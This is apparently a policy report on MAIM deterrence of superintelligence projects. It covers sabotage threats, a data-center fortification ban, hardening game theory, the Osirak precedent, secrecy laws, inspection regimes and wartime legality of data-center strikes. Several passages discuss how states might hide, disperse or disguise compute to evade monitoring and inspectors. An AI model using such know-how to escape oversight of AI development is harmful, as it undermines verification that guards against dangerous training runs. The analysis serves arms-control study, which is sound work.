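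Under MAIM, a state threatens to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. If the threat of sabotage is believable, a government may decide that a bid for dominance would waste money, and then nobody has to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend, but they think states should work to keep it stable. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would put large data centers in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them spare data centers that only serve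 ordinary customers. Eventually, AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules.

### The proposed ban on fortification

Hendrycks and colleagues also want formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centers. They consider fortification too slow and expensive to work well, but they worry that even a rumor of it could convince a state that its rival was preparing a bid for dominance.

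These proposals are modeled on the 1972 ABM Treaty from SALT I, which banned nationwide missile defenses and limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended areas each, with up to 100 interceptors per area. One area could surround the capital and the other a field of missile silos. In 1974 the two sides reduced this to one area each. The rationale was that a country with good missile defenses might be tempted to attack first, because it would have to stop only the few missiles that survived its strike, and that the other side would respond to such defenses by building more missiles to overwhelm them.

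The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the treaty left cities exposed but let both governments harden their missile silos as much as they liked. The United States even used its one permitted missile defense to protect a silo field in North Dakota. A ban on fortifying data centers would instead expose the project that rivals fear and, if the sites were remote, keep most civilians out of danger. That is more humane, but losing a data center is far less terrible than losing a city, so the threat is less likely to deter a government that badly wants what the data center might produce.

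A fortification ban would also be harder to define. Missile defense needs interceptors and very large radars, which have few other uses. In 1983 the United States spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place the ABM Treaty did not allow, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. Fortification is much less distinctive, because an operator might want thick concrete walls to protect against storms, fire or burglars, or might choose a former mine as a cheap place to keep servers cool.

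The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 when George W. Bush withdrew the United States, arguing that the country had to defend itself against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states, which the treaty did not bind. An American-Chinese ban on fortification could likewise fail if a third country started launching drones at data centers. The parties could reduce this risk by allowing light protection, such as screens around generators. A screen may stop a small drone but would do little against a major power's heavy missiles, so allowing it would hardly weaken MAIM.

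### The argument, premise by premise

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks MAIM into three premises and estimates how likely each is. It assumes that the United States is ahead and China is considering sabotage, but notes that the roles could be reversed.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Main reason for | Main reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
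| If so, China sabotages US projects enough to delay them by at least six months | 60% | Governments take great risks to preserve their sovereignty | The US might retaliate, and China may expect to catch up anyway |
| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Development might continue in hardened or dispersed data centers |

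Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about a 25% chance that MAIM would hold back AI development. Multiplying them is valid because the last two already assume that the earlier premises hold, but the estimates are one researcher's judgments, not measurements.

Hardening matters mostly for the last two premises. If it cut the chance that the United States would back down from 60% to 30%, the total would fall to about 13%. If China also expected its attacks to fail, and the chance that it would try fell from 60% to, say, 40%, the total would be about 8%. These reductions are only illustrative, but they show why supporters of MAIM care so much about whether data centers are buried under a few meters of rock.

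Delaney does not recommend MAIM. He points out that someone who favors it should want data centers to be remote but not to have the highest level of cybersecurity, which would keep China from seeing what was happening or stopping it without missiles. Someone who would rather let the United States race ahead should want hardened data centers and methods for training across many sites. These are opposite policies, so a government can't put off the choice by doing some of each.

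### Would a rival notice in time?

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it recognizes one. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China could recognize such projects reliably. Chips and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to keep up, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because stealing a rival's secrets looks much the same whether the aim is to monitor the project or to copy it.

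Arnold worries that a government might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless cloud-computing project. It might not wait for good evidence before attacking, because being dominated would be so bad.

Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. It then sees a warning sign that appears in 80% of real cases and 20% of harmless ones. The chance rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If the government considers domination five times as bad as the war that an attack would start, and expects the attack to work, it should attack whenever the chance is above 20%. So it attacks, despite a 69% chance that the rival wasn't close to a decisive breakthrough.

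Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to react. They don't think deterrence needs precise red lines, since American generals have never specified which cyberattack would lead to a nuclear response, and nobody has tested their limits by shutting down the American power grid.

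MAIM's proponents are right that governments would spy on each other and fear the worst even without it. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare attacks and publicize their willingness to launch them, which makes a mistaken warning more likely to end in an attack. Starting with small cyberattacks would limit the damage from each mistake. It would also reduce how much evidence a government needs before acting, so there might be more mistakes.

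*Refining MAIM* (2025), a single-author MIRI essay that does not claim to represent the whole institute's views, finds the plan for inspections circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a line, but it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it without inspections. The essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, because outsiders can observe those more easily. This would make MAIM's threats easier to apply, but states would also have to forgo some harmless uses of AI.

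Leaving a data center exposed does little to solve this problem, because inspectors could learn far more inside a declared tunnel than from satellite images of an ordinary hall.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Attacking a nuclear power's data centers is extremely risky, whether or not it is legal. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that they fear nuclear retaliation more than the possibility of American dominance.

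Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a good objection to trying to destroy a whole AI industry, but an attacker may need to stop only one project. A large training run today depends on one site or a handful, so a few successful strikes might stop it.

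Dispersal could make Mazarr's objection much stronger. As the earlier example of five weapons and twenty sites shows, an owner can keep most of its capacity without extra concrete, so a ban that covered only burial and armor would leave a large loophole. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to be one of the MAIM paper's authors accepts this and suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralized. That would also help inspectors, but governments would have to make themselves easier to disable in a war over something else.

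Hendrycks and Khoja answer doubts about credibility by pointing to gradual escalation. A state that begins with cyberattacks can demonstrate its determination before it has to consider missiles. They also say that MAIM works even if the victim never learns who attacked it. These two advantages are hard to combine, because while an anonymous attack can delay a project, the owner can't learn from it whose limits the project has crossed or what would make the attacks stop.

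### Would sabotage be enough?

Many attacks would only cause delays. Developers watch training closely and keep backups, so they can usually return to the last good copy of the model after a cyberattack. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Its author has also seen the United States and China repeatedly sabotage each other in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. However, a few exercises are weak evidence about a real conflict.

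Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed. A government would then have little to lose by continuing its program.

A threat to destroy only the project may not deter a government that places a very high value on AI dominance. For example, if a government thinks it has a 10% chance of finishing before anyone can stop it, and it values dominance at $10 trillion, the attempt has an expected value of $1 trillion. It could lose $300 billion of data centers and still consider the gamble worthwhile. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something besides the data centers, which is more dangerous for everybody.

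Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. Rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, and so push developers towards safer ones. A government that continued anyway would also have to spend money and time on protection instead of research. This seems reasonable, since even a year's delay might give researchers time to make the systems safer. But it is a much more modest claim than that MAIM would deter every state from trying to build superintelligence.

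Hendrycks and Khoja's argument also depends on data centers being slow to protect. They write that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. But if building a gigawatt of capacity underground takes three to six years, as estimated earlier, a patient government could do it. MAIM might therefore work best for the next few years, and they describe it as a way to gain time until states can verify each other's behavior.

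### Exposure to everyone else

An American data center exposed to China is also exposed to Russia. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the MAIM authors, says that Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting superintelligence first, might also threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might even prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their best models.

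Even if Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as acceptable AI development, a government outside the agreement might still attack either of them. A country without a strong AI program could see nearly any further progress by the leading countries as a threat.

A country might attack data centers for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan, to gain leverage or weaken the other's economy. Iran damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in retaliation for air strikes, with no sign that it was trying to delay superintelligence. A promise to keep those sites exposed for the sake of MAIM would not have made them safer.

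Smaller countries would bear much of this risk. The United Arab Emirates is unlikely to build superintelligence on its own, but it hosts large American-linked data centers within range of Iranian drones. If the major powers discouraged it from hardening them, it would be accepting danger from Iran to preserve a balance between the United States and China.

### Why each state would want to be the only one protected

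Even states that liked mutual exposure would be tempted to abandon it. Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each protect their main AI project or leave it exposed. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each state, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B stays exposed | B protects its project |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays exposed** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A protects its project** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

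A does best when its project is protected and B's is exposed, because A can then stop B's project and B can't stop A's. If B's project stays exposed, A gets a payoff of 4 by protecting its own and 3 by leaving it exposed. If B protects its project, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by staying exposed. So A should protect its project whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. They both end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both stayed exposed.

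Political scientists call this a security dilemma, because what one state does to feel safer makes the other less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The numbers depend on the assumption that each state would rather both be exposed than both be protected. Someone who thinks sabotage is more dangerous than superintelligence would swap the 3s and the 2s, and the dilemma would disappear because both states would protect themselves.

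### What changes when protection is slow and visible

In the table, both states decide at the same time and in secret whether to protect their data centers. In practice, digging a tunnel takes years, and the rival can see the excavated rock piling up.

Suppose the numbers are points per year, a tunnel takes four years to build, and both governments look ten years ahead. If neither digs, each gets 30 points. If A digs openly and B starts a tunnel six months later, A gets 3 points a year while it is building, 4 points a year for the half year when only A is protected, and 2 points a year after that. A's total is 12 + 2 + 11 = 25, so it would have done better by not digging. The agreement is much easier to keep when digging is visible, because neither side can gain much of a lead.

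Now suppose A digs secretly and B notices only when the tunnel is finished. A is the only protected state for the next four years, and its total is 12 + 16 + 4 = 32. In this case A benefits from digging, but only because it hid the construction. If this is roughly right, early notice of construction could achieve much of what MAIM's supporters expect from a ban.

B might also attack instead of digging. In the open version, B would have had 30 points if A had never started its tunnel. Once A starts, B ends up with 23.5 if it can build a tunnel of its own and only 18 if it can't. An attack that was certain to stop A's tunnel would therefore look worthwhile to B if the attack itself lost B less than 6.5 points in the first case, or less than 12 in the second. A state that can't build its own tunnel has the stronger reason to strike, and it has to do so before A's tunnel offers any protection.

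Supporters of MAIM partly intend this. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article says a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that if a rival hardens its project and refuses to negotiate or be transparent despite earlier warnings, others will have ample proof of its belligerent intentions.

Hardening alone is poor evidence that a government is seeking dominance. Suppose 20% of governments with large AI projects are seeking dominance, and 90% of those would bury their data centers. If 60% of the other governments would also bury theirs because they fear missiles, then seeing a tunnel raises the chance that its owner seeks dominance only from 20% to 27%. Refusing inspectors would be stronger evidence, but as Iran's case shows, a government that fears attack may also refuse them.

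Threatening anyone who digs could also give owners good reason to hide a tunnel until it is deep enough to survive an attack. Iran may have kept quiet about Fordow for this reason. A government that would otherwise have declared its tunnel on the first day might disguise it as a mine, and other states would lose the early notice that makes mutual restraint possible. To get owners to report construction early, an agreement has to make doing so reasonably safe.

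### Iraq after Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the best-known case for studying how a government responds when its exposed project is bombed. Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the French-built research reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. The reactor stood in the open, and Iraq had accepted international inspections there.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraqi sources and interviewed scientists from Iraq's nuclear program. She concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons program. Iraq had already been interested in nuclear weapons, but its efforts had been unfocused. After the attack, Saddam Hussein gave the scientists much firmer support, and they switched from reactors to uranium enrichment, which was slower and more difficult for Iraq but easier to hide.

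Iraq responded with disguise and some dispersal, and mostly didn't build underground. It built its main enrichment plant at Tarmiya in what looked like ordinary industrial buildings, with no obvious security fence of its own, and brought in electricity through buried cables. It was also building a near copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km away.

This worked very well against foreign intelligence. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's official survey of the air campaign. Inspectors later found more than twenty. Tarmiya is an uncomfortable precedent for AI monitoring because its enrichment machines were designed to use about as much electricity as a large data center.

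The attack still delayed Iraq in some ways. It destroyed the reactor, and Iraq had no bomb ten years later. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq was close to being able to build one by then, but nobody knows how far it would have got with Osirak intact. Iraq was also at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, which would have given it a reason to want nuclear weapons even if Israel had never attacked.

Other cases don't show a consistent pattern. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have restarted the program. Iran said it built Fordow in response to threats against Natanz, which no one had yet bombed. So an attack can make a government more determined and secretive, but it doesn't always, and a threat alone can sometimes have the same effect.

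A state whose data centers had been bombed might find it harder to recover than Iraq did. It would need tens or hundreds of thousands of new chips, and other countries could try to cut off the supply. But if many of its chips survived, it could follow Iraq's example by moving them into ordinary buildings, each too small for satellites to identify reliably. The attack would then have delayed the program but left other countries knowing much less about it.

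### Would protected data centers calm a crisis?

Many nuclear strategists would find it strange to keep an important asset exposed on purpose. If two countries have 100 missiles each, and whichever attacks first can destroy 90 of the other's, both have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis. If better silos and submarines limit the losses from a first strike to 10 missiles, attacking first achieves little and both governments can wait.

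Mazarr draws on this history to argue that MAIM gets nuclear deterrence backwards. He says the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, so that nobody could expect an attack to succeed.

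Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar case in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to build a more resilient AI industry and prepare defenses against new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy would aim to avoid disaster whichever country got ahead, without slowing AI development or trying to win the race.

The comparison with missiles is weak in an important way, because a protected AI project keeps improving. A missile in a strong silo is dangerous mainly if its owner decides to fire it, and the silo gives the owner less reason to hurry. A rival that fears what an AI project will become is unlikely to be reassured by protection that makes the project impossible to stop. The rival might attack while it still can, causing the crisis that protection was supposed to prevent.

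How much this matters depends mostly on how AI develops. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment when one country gains total superiority. James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI could not make a state highly confident that it could destroy a well-organized nuclear force. If they are right, a protected data center is not much more alarming than a protected factory, and hardening should make both sides calmer. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a project could suddenly produce overwhelming power, hardening could be extremely provocative.

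Governments may have to decide without knowing who is right. Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a rival might attack a harmless project because it fears a breakthrough that was never going to happen. Both sides would then be safer if the rival could check what was happening inside the data center.

Mazarr's advice to hide infrastructure is hard to reconcile with his call for the best possible knowledge of China's AI programs, because the United States would know less if China followed the same advice. Hardening and declared dispersal don't have this drawback.

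Inspections could also make the nuclear comparison more accurate. START I could let each side hide missiles because the other side had already counted them. If inspectors could confirm that a data center under a mountain was not training a forbidden model, rivals would have much less to fear from its protection. Until such checks are reliable, rivals would still have to rely partly on trust that no forbidden training was happening there.

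Enforcement would remain a problem even with perfect inspections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed in 2023 that countries in an agreement to halt frontier AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike. If inspectors found a violation in a deep tunnel, an air strike might not be able to destroy the data center. The other parties could still attack the site's power and cooling, or stop selling the country chips and spare parts, but the owner could copy any models it had already trained to another site.

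## Critical infrastructure status and the secrecy it brings

Other states can inspect a data center only if its government shares the plans and opens the doors, and domestic law may forbid officials to do either. Many governments now treat data centers as critical national infrastructure, meaning assets they consider essential, and the Gulf strikes gave others a reason to follow. Designation generally means that owners have to protect the site and report serious incidents, while officials help them in an emergency. Both also become more careful about publishing where the site is, how it is laid out and where it is weak. (Whether designation affects an attacker's right to target the site is a separate question, for the law of armed conflict.)

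Secrecy is the main difficulty for an AI agreement, though it is often less serious than it looks. Most secrecy rules exist to keep saboteurs from finding plans in public records. An agreement would only require a government to share the plans with a few foreign officials, which it can do without publishing them. But some rules also restrict what officials can tell other governments, and those could prevent a state from declaring its sites.

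### Britain's register and who could see it

Britain designated its data centers as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, the first addition to its list of critical sectors since 2015. In the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, ministers promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and help from the emergency services. The UK government's *Data centres*, a factsheet updated in March 2026, acknowledges that the designation set no minimum security standards.

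Those standards are supposed to come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was close to becoming law at the end of November 2026. The House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would cover data centers with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or 10 MW if the owner uses the site only for its own computing. Operators would have to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, which could demand information, interview staff and enter premises.

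This would give Britain a list of many sites a tenth as large as those satellites can reliably find. But the higher threshold for companies that do their own computing leaves a gap. A developer could train its models in twenty 5 MW buildings that it owned, with a total of 100 MW, enough for roughly 67,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and no building would reach the 10 MW threshold. An AI agreement that relied on this register would have to add up the capacity of each owner's sites.

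The bill also exempts sites run by the intelligence agencies and those that handle secret or top secret data for the government. Even Ofcom would have no oversight of them.

Sharing information abroad would be harder still. Under the bill as introduced, British officials could tell a foreign authority about an incident at a cloud or IT services company, but would have to leave out confidential information and anything that might harm the company's security or commercial interests, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). In October 2026 the government also promised to limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.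 China is in none of these groups, and a new international inspectorate might not qualify either. Parliament would probably have to pass a separate law before Ofcom could give its records to either.

Britain also uses an incentive to get information without compelling anyone. Under its voluntary Data Centre Covenant, published in October 2026, developers of "strategic" data centers can get faster grid connections if they pass five tests. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) lists sharing information with the government as part of the security test. An AI agreement could use the same incentive by having each state reserve large grid connections for declared sites, although this would have little effect on sites that generate their own power.

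### American protection for what companies volunteer

American law focuses on protecting information. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* describes a federal commission's proposal to exempt information about critical infrastructure from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The commission proposed the exemption because companies were reluctant to share confidential details with the government. Congress adopted the proposal in 2002.

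A company can now voluntarily send details of its weaknesses to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If CISA accepts them as protected information, the public can't obtain them through a records request, and a federal employee who leaks them can go to prison for up to a year. The regulation (eCFR) provides for secure sharing with state and local governments. Sharing with foreign governments was more contentious, and the Department of Homeland Security listed it among the major issues with its interim rule when it published the final rule (Federal Register, 2006).

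The protection covers only what companies volunteer, so it is a weaker obstacle to a treaty than it seems. The 2002 law lets the government obtain the same facts in other ways. If Congress required every large data center to declare its floor plan under an AI agreement, the declaration would be a separate record that the protection would not cover, even if the company had already given CISA an identical drawing.

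Congress would still have to act, because the Trade Secrets Act bars federal officials from disclosing companies' confidential information unless another law authorizes it. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would matter less, because they let the government refuse a journalist's request but don't stop it from informing a treaty partner.

### Germany after the Berlin blackout

In early January 2026, arsonists burned power cables in southwest Berlin and cut off electricity to about 45,000 households, some for several days. German politicians complained that the country had put "glass-box transparency" ahead of security, according to osna.fm's *Germany to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Protection After Power Outage*. They worried that public records could show saboteurs which cables to attack.

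Parliament was already working on a law to protect critical facilities, and cited the attack in a resolution it adopted alongside the law (Bundestag, 2026). The law took effect on 17 March and, according to Schmidt (2026), sets Germany's first cross-sector minimum standards for physical protection. On transparency duties, it says only that the government's national strategy will include considerations about them (*Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557 und zur Stärkung der Resilienz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026, opening paragraph). It did not abolish any duty to publish data.

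It is also uncertain how many AI data centers the law will affect. According to PwC Legal (2026), a facility normally counts as critical if it supplies at least 500,000 people. A site that only trains models may supply nobody directly. A draft regulation that began circulating in May is meant to specify which facilities are covered and could use a different measure for data centers, such as power capacity. The EU directive behind the law leaves most duties for digital infrastructure to separate cybersecurity rules, although member states can go further.

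### What the EU already collects

Although Germany is considering publishing less, the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report figures such as floor area, installed power, energy use and water use. A 500 kW site holds about 330 to 500 H100-equivalents, so the directive covers sites as small as about a twentieth of the size that satellites reliably find.

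The directive lets owners withhold trade secrets from publication, and it exempts data centers used exclusively for defense or civil protection. The European Commission's 2024 rules for the database go further by keeping the figures for individual sites confidential, so the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

An AI agreement could work the same way. If a country declared 40 sites totaling 2 GW, the inspectorate could see the capacity of each site, while the public would see only the number of sites and the total capacity. An attacker would learn very little from the public figures, but inspectors could compare each site's declared capacity with its substation and cooling equipment.

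The EU collected its figures to save energy, though, and they would need additions. They don't include a count of AI chips, and the defense exemption leaves out some of the sites a rival would most want to know about.

### China's wider discretion

China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure cover networks and systems whose failure could seriously harm national security, in fields such as communications, energy, finance and defense. The regulator for each sector decides which systems qualify and notifies their operators. It does not publish a list, so outsiders may not know whether a particular AI data center is included.

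Operators have to assess their security every year, and nobody may probe a designated system for weaknesses without permission. That rule is aimed at hackers, but it might also apply to an inspector who wants to attach a monitoring device to the network. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, also requires operators to keep important data in China unless they have a legitimate need to send it abroad and the transfer passes a security assessment. Detailed chip records could well count as important data.

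The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, is broader still, covering economic and technological matters as well as defense. The detailed lists of what counts as secret are often secret themselves, so if officials refused to reveal a data center's capacity, another government might have no way to check whether the law required them to.

However, China's secrecy laws have not prevented inspections when its government wanted them. China has hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Chinese officials can authorize exceptions to most secrecy rules, probably more easily than the British or American governments can pass a new law. They could also withdraw the exceptions more easily, so a treaty partner would want them written into the agreement rather than left to Chinese officials to decide later.

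### Which rule could block each item

An AI agreement would need at least five things from each declared site:

| What inspectors need | Rules that could block it | What would resolve the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Chinese state secrets law; British exemption for classified sites | Coordinates shared with treaty partners but not published |
| Power capacity | Confidentiality of individual figures in the EU database | Permission for inspectors to see individual figures |
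| Floor plan | American protection of volunteered plans; Chinese state secrets law | A legal duty to submit plans under the agreement |
| Chip count | Trade secrets laws; Chinese limits on sending data abroad | Counts reported only to the inspectorate |
| Access | Owners' right to refuse entry; limits on probing Chinese systems | A law that lets foreign inspectors in under agreed conditions |

Location should be the easiest detail to share, at least for large sites that satellites can find anyway. Keeping power capacity secret also protects little when the substation is visible. The floor plan of a buried site is much more sensitive because it would help an attacker.

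Chip counts are sensitive mainly for commercial reasons. If a competitor knew that a company had just installed 50,000 chips, it could estimate how large a model the company planned to train. None of the British, American or EU rules described here requires operators to report chip counts routinely, so the agreement would have to create a duty to report them as well as a duty to keep them confidential.

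Giving international inspectors access would require the most new law. The proposed power to enter a data center would belong to Ofcom, a British regulator, and foreign inspectors could not use it. The United States faced this problem when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Congress let officials seek a warrant if the owner of a chemical plant refused to admit international inspectors.

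### How inspectors work around secrets

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have had rules for visiting secret sites since the 1990s. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons. But the state can't use managed access to stop the agency from doing the work needed to establish that no undeclared nuclear material or activity is present.

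The Chemical Weapons Convention gives more detail on what a host may do during a challenge inspection, which one member can request if it suspects another of cheating. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random to inspect. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way.

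Inspecting rooms chosen at random, like inspecting sites chosen at random, is much more likely to catch violations spread across many of them than a violation confined to one. Random selection also works only if the host can't move the evidence after the inspectors choose. Unlike a chemical reactor, a training run can be moved to another hall in minutes.

Logging off the computers at a data center would be an even bigger problem, because it could stop the activity that inspectors came to check. At a chemical plant, logging off hides business records but leaves the reactors and pipes for inspectors to examine. An AI agreement would have to prohibit logging off while letting operators cover screens and withhold the model itself. Inspectors would still need the readings from power sensors and network taps.

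No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so states have also never tested its rules in the hardest cases. Routine visits to declared plants are much better evidence that companies can admit foreign inspectors without losing their secrets.

### The American national security exclusion

The United States accepted the Additional Protocol in 2009 with an exception that lets it exclude any activity of direct national security significance, along with related places and information. It alone decides what qualifies. It can also use managed access to protect such activities without excluding them entirely.

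This exclusion did limited damage to the purpose of nuclear inspections in the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the country as a nuclear weapon state, so the International Atomic Energy Agency was not trying to prove that the country had no bombs. American officials mostly wanted to show other countries that US industry would accept similar inspections. States that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons don't have this exclusion.

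In an AI agreement, the same clause would be far more harmful, because a military or intelligence agency might be the most likely to attempt the dangerous training run that the parties want to prevent. Suppose each side declared 50 sites and excluded five of them. Those five could hold enough chips for the forbidden run, and inspectors could visit the other 45 every week without finding it.

A state can create an exclusion in its own law even if the treaty has none. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not give its members. If every member passed a similar law, a government with something to hide could always refuse inspection.

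Managed access is a better model for secret AI sites. A military data center might admit only inspectors with security clearances from both sides, or let them read sealed sensors without entering the halls. The parties could also exclude a small amount of capacity, such as 5 MW each, if they were confident it was too small to matter. That would require an accurate chip count everywhere else and some proof that the excluded site could not grow.

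### Keeping secrets from the public but not from partners

The nuclear and chemical regimes both keep most of their information secret from the public, but the chemical regime shares more of it with its members. The IAEA keeps a facility's design details mostly to itself and reports its conclusions, while members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can see much of what other members declare, under rules for handling confidential information. The convention's inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and a special commission can settle disputes between states about leaks.

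Congress made a similar distinction when it implemented the Additional Protocol. It exempted the information that companies supplied from the Freedom of Information Act, even though the government collected it only to send it to an international agency. A law could likewise require a data center's owner to give inspectors its floor plan while protecting the owner from having to give it to a newspaper.

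Sharing with fewer people also makes leaks less likely. If each person who can read a file has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of a leak that year is about 18% with 20 readers and 87% with 200. The real chances are unknown, but the added risk from more readers is a good reason to give the floor plans of buried sites to a small inspectorate rather than to every government in the agreement.

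As with decoys, confidentiality is much less reassuring when a state fears its own treaty partner. The United States and China would each worry that the other's inspectors might pass a floor plan to military planners.

An older IAEA rule could reduce this risk. Under the standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a government can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises. The agency doesn't receive a copy, but the government must keep the documents available for inspectors to re-examine. For a buried data center, inspectors could compare the drawings with the tunnel, then leave them in a sealed safe on site. The inspectors would still remember roughly where the cooling pipes were, but they wouldn't have a drawing precise enough to aim a bomb.

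## When the law of armed conflict protects a data center

In a war, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, determines whether an enemy may bomb a data center. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally. It classifies every object, whether a bridge, a factory or a data center, as either a military objective, which an army may attack, or a civilian object, which it may not. Designating data centers as critical national infrastructure, as Britain has done, doesn't affect whether an enemy may bomb them.

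The main tests are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including China, Russia, Ukraine, the UAE and Bahrain, but not the United States, Israel, Iran, India or Pakistan. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them legally required, still binds those five. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies customary law to the March 2026 strikes because Iran never joined the protocol. The basic tests are much the same under the protocol and customary law, and the US military's manual accepts the protocol's definition of a military objective.

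### Does the site help an army fight?

Article 52(2) of the protocol sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a commercial data center contributes to military action usually depends on its use (what it does now) and its purpose (what someone intends it to do later). A site that stores military intelligence or runs AI for military operations clearly contributes, but one that only stores personnel records for park rangers doesn't, even if the rangers work for the army.

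Past work on a model that a military uses isn't enough to make a data center a target. The United States reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model to speed up its air strikes on Iran, and Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an Amazon data center in Indiana. The Intercept (2026) asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer at Harvard, whether this made the Indiana site a target. He answered that it depends on what the site is doing when the bomb hits, and that it could be a target if it is training a model that the military uses in operations at that time.

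Lawyers disagree more about future use. According to Just Security, a contract between Amazon and an army is irrelevant by itself, because a data center loses protection only if that particular building serves the military or is almost certain to do so later. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, read "purpose" more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract can be enough to show intended military use, and that unusually powerful computers might qualify because an army could use them for battlefield simulations.

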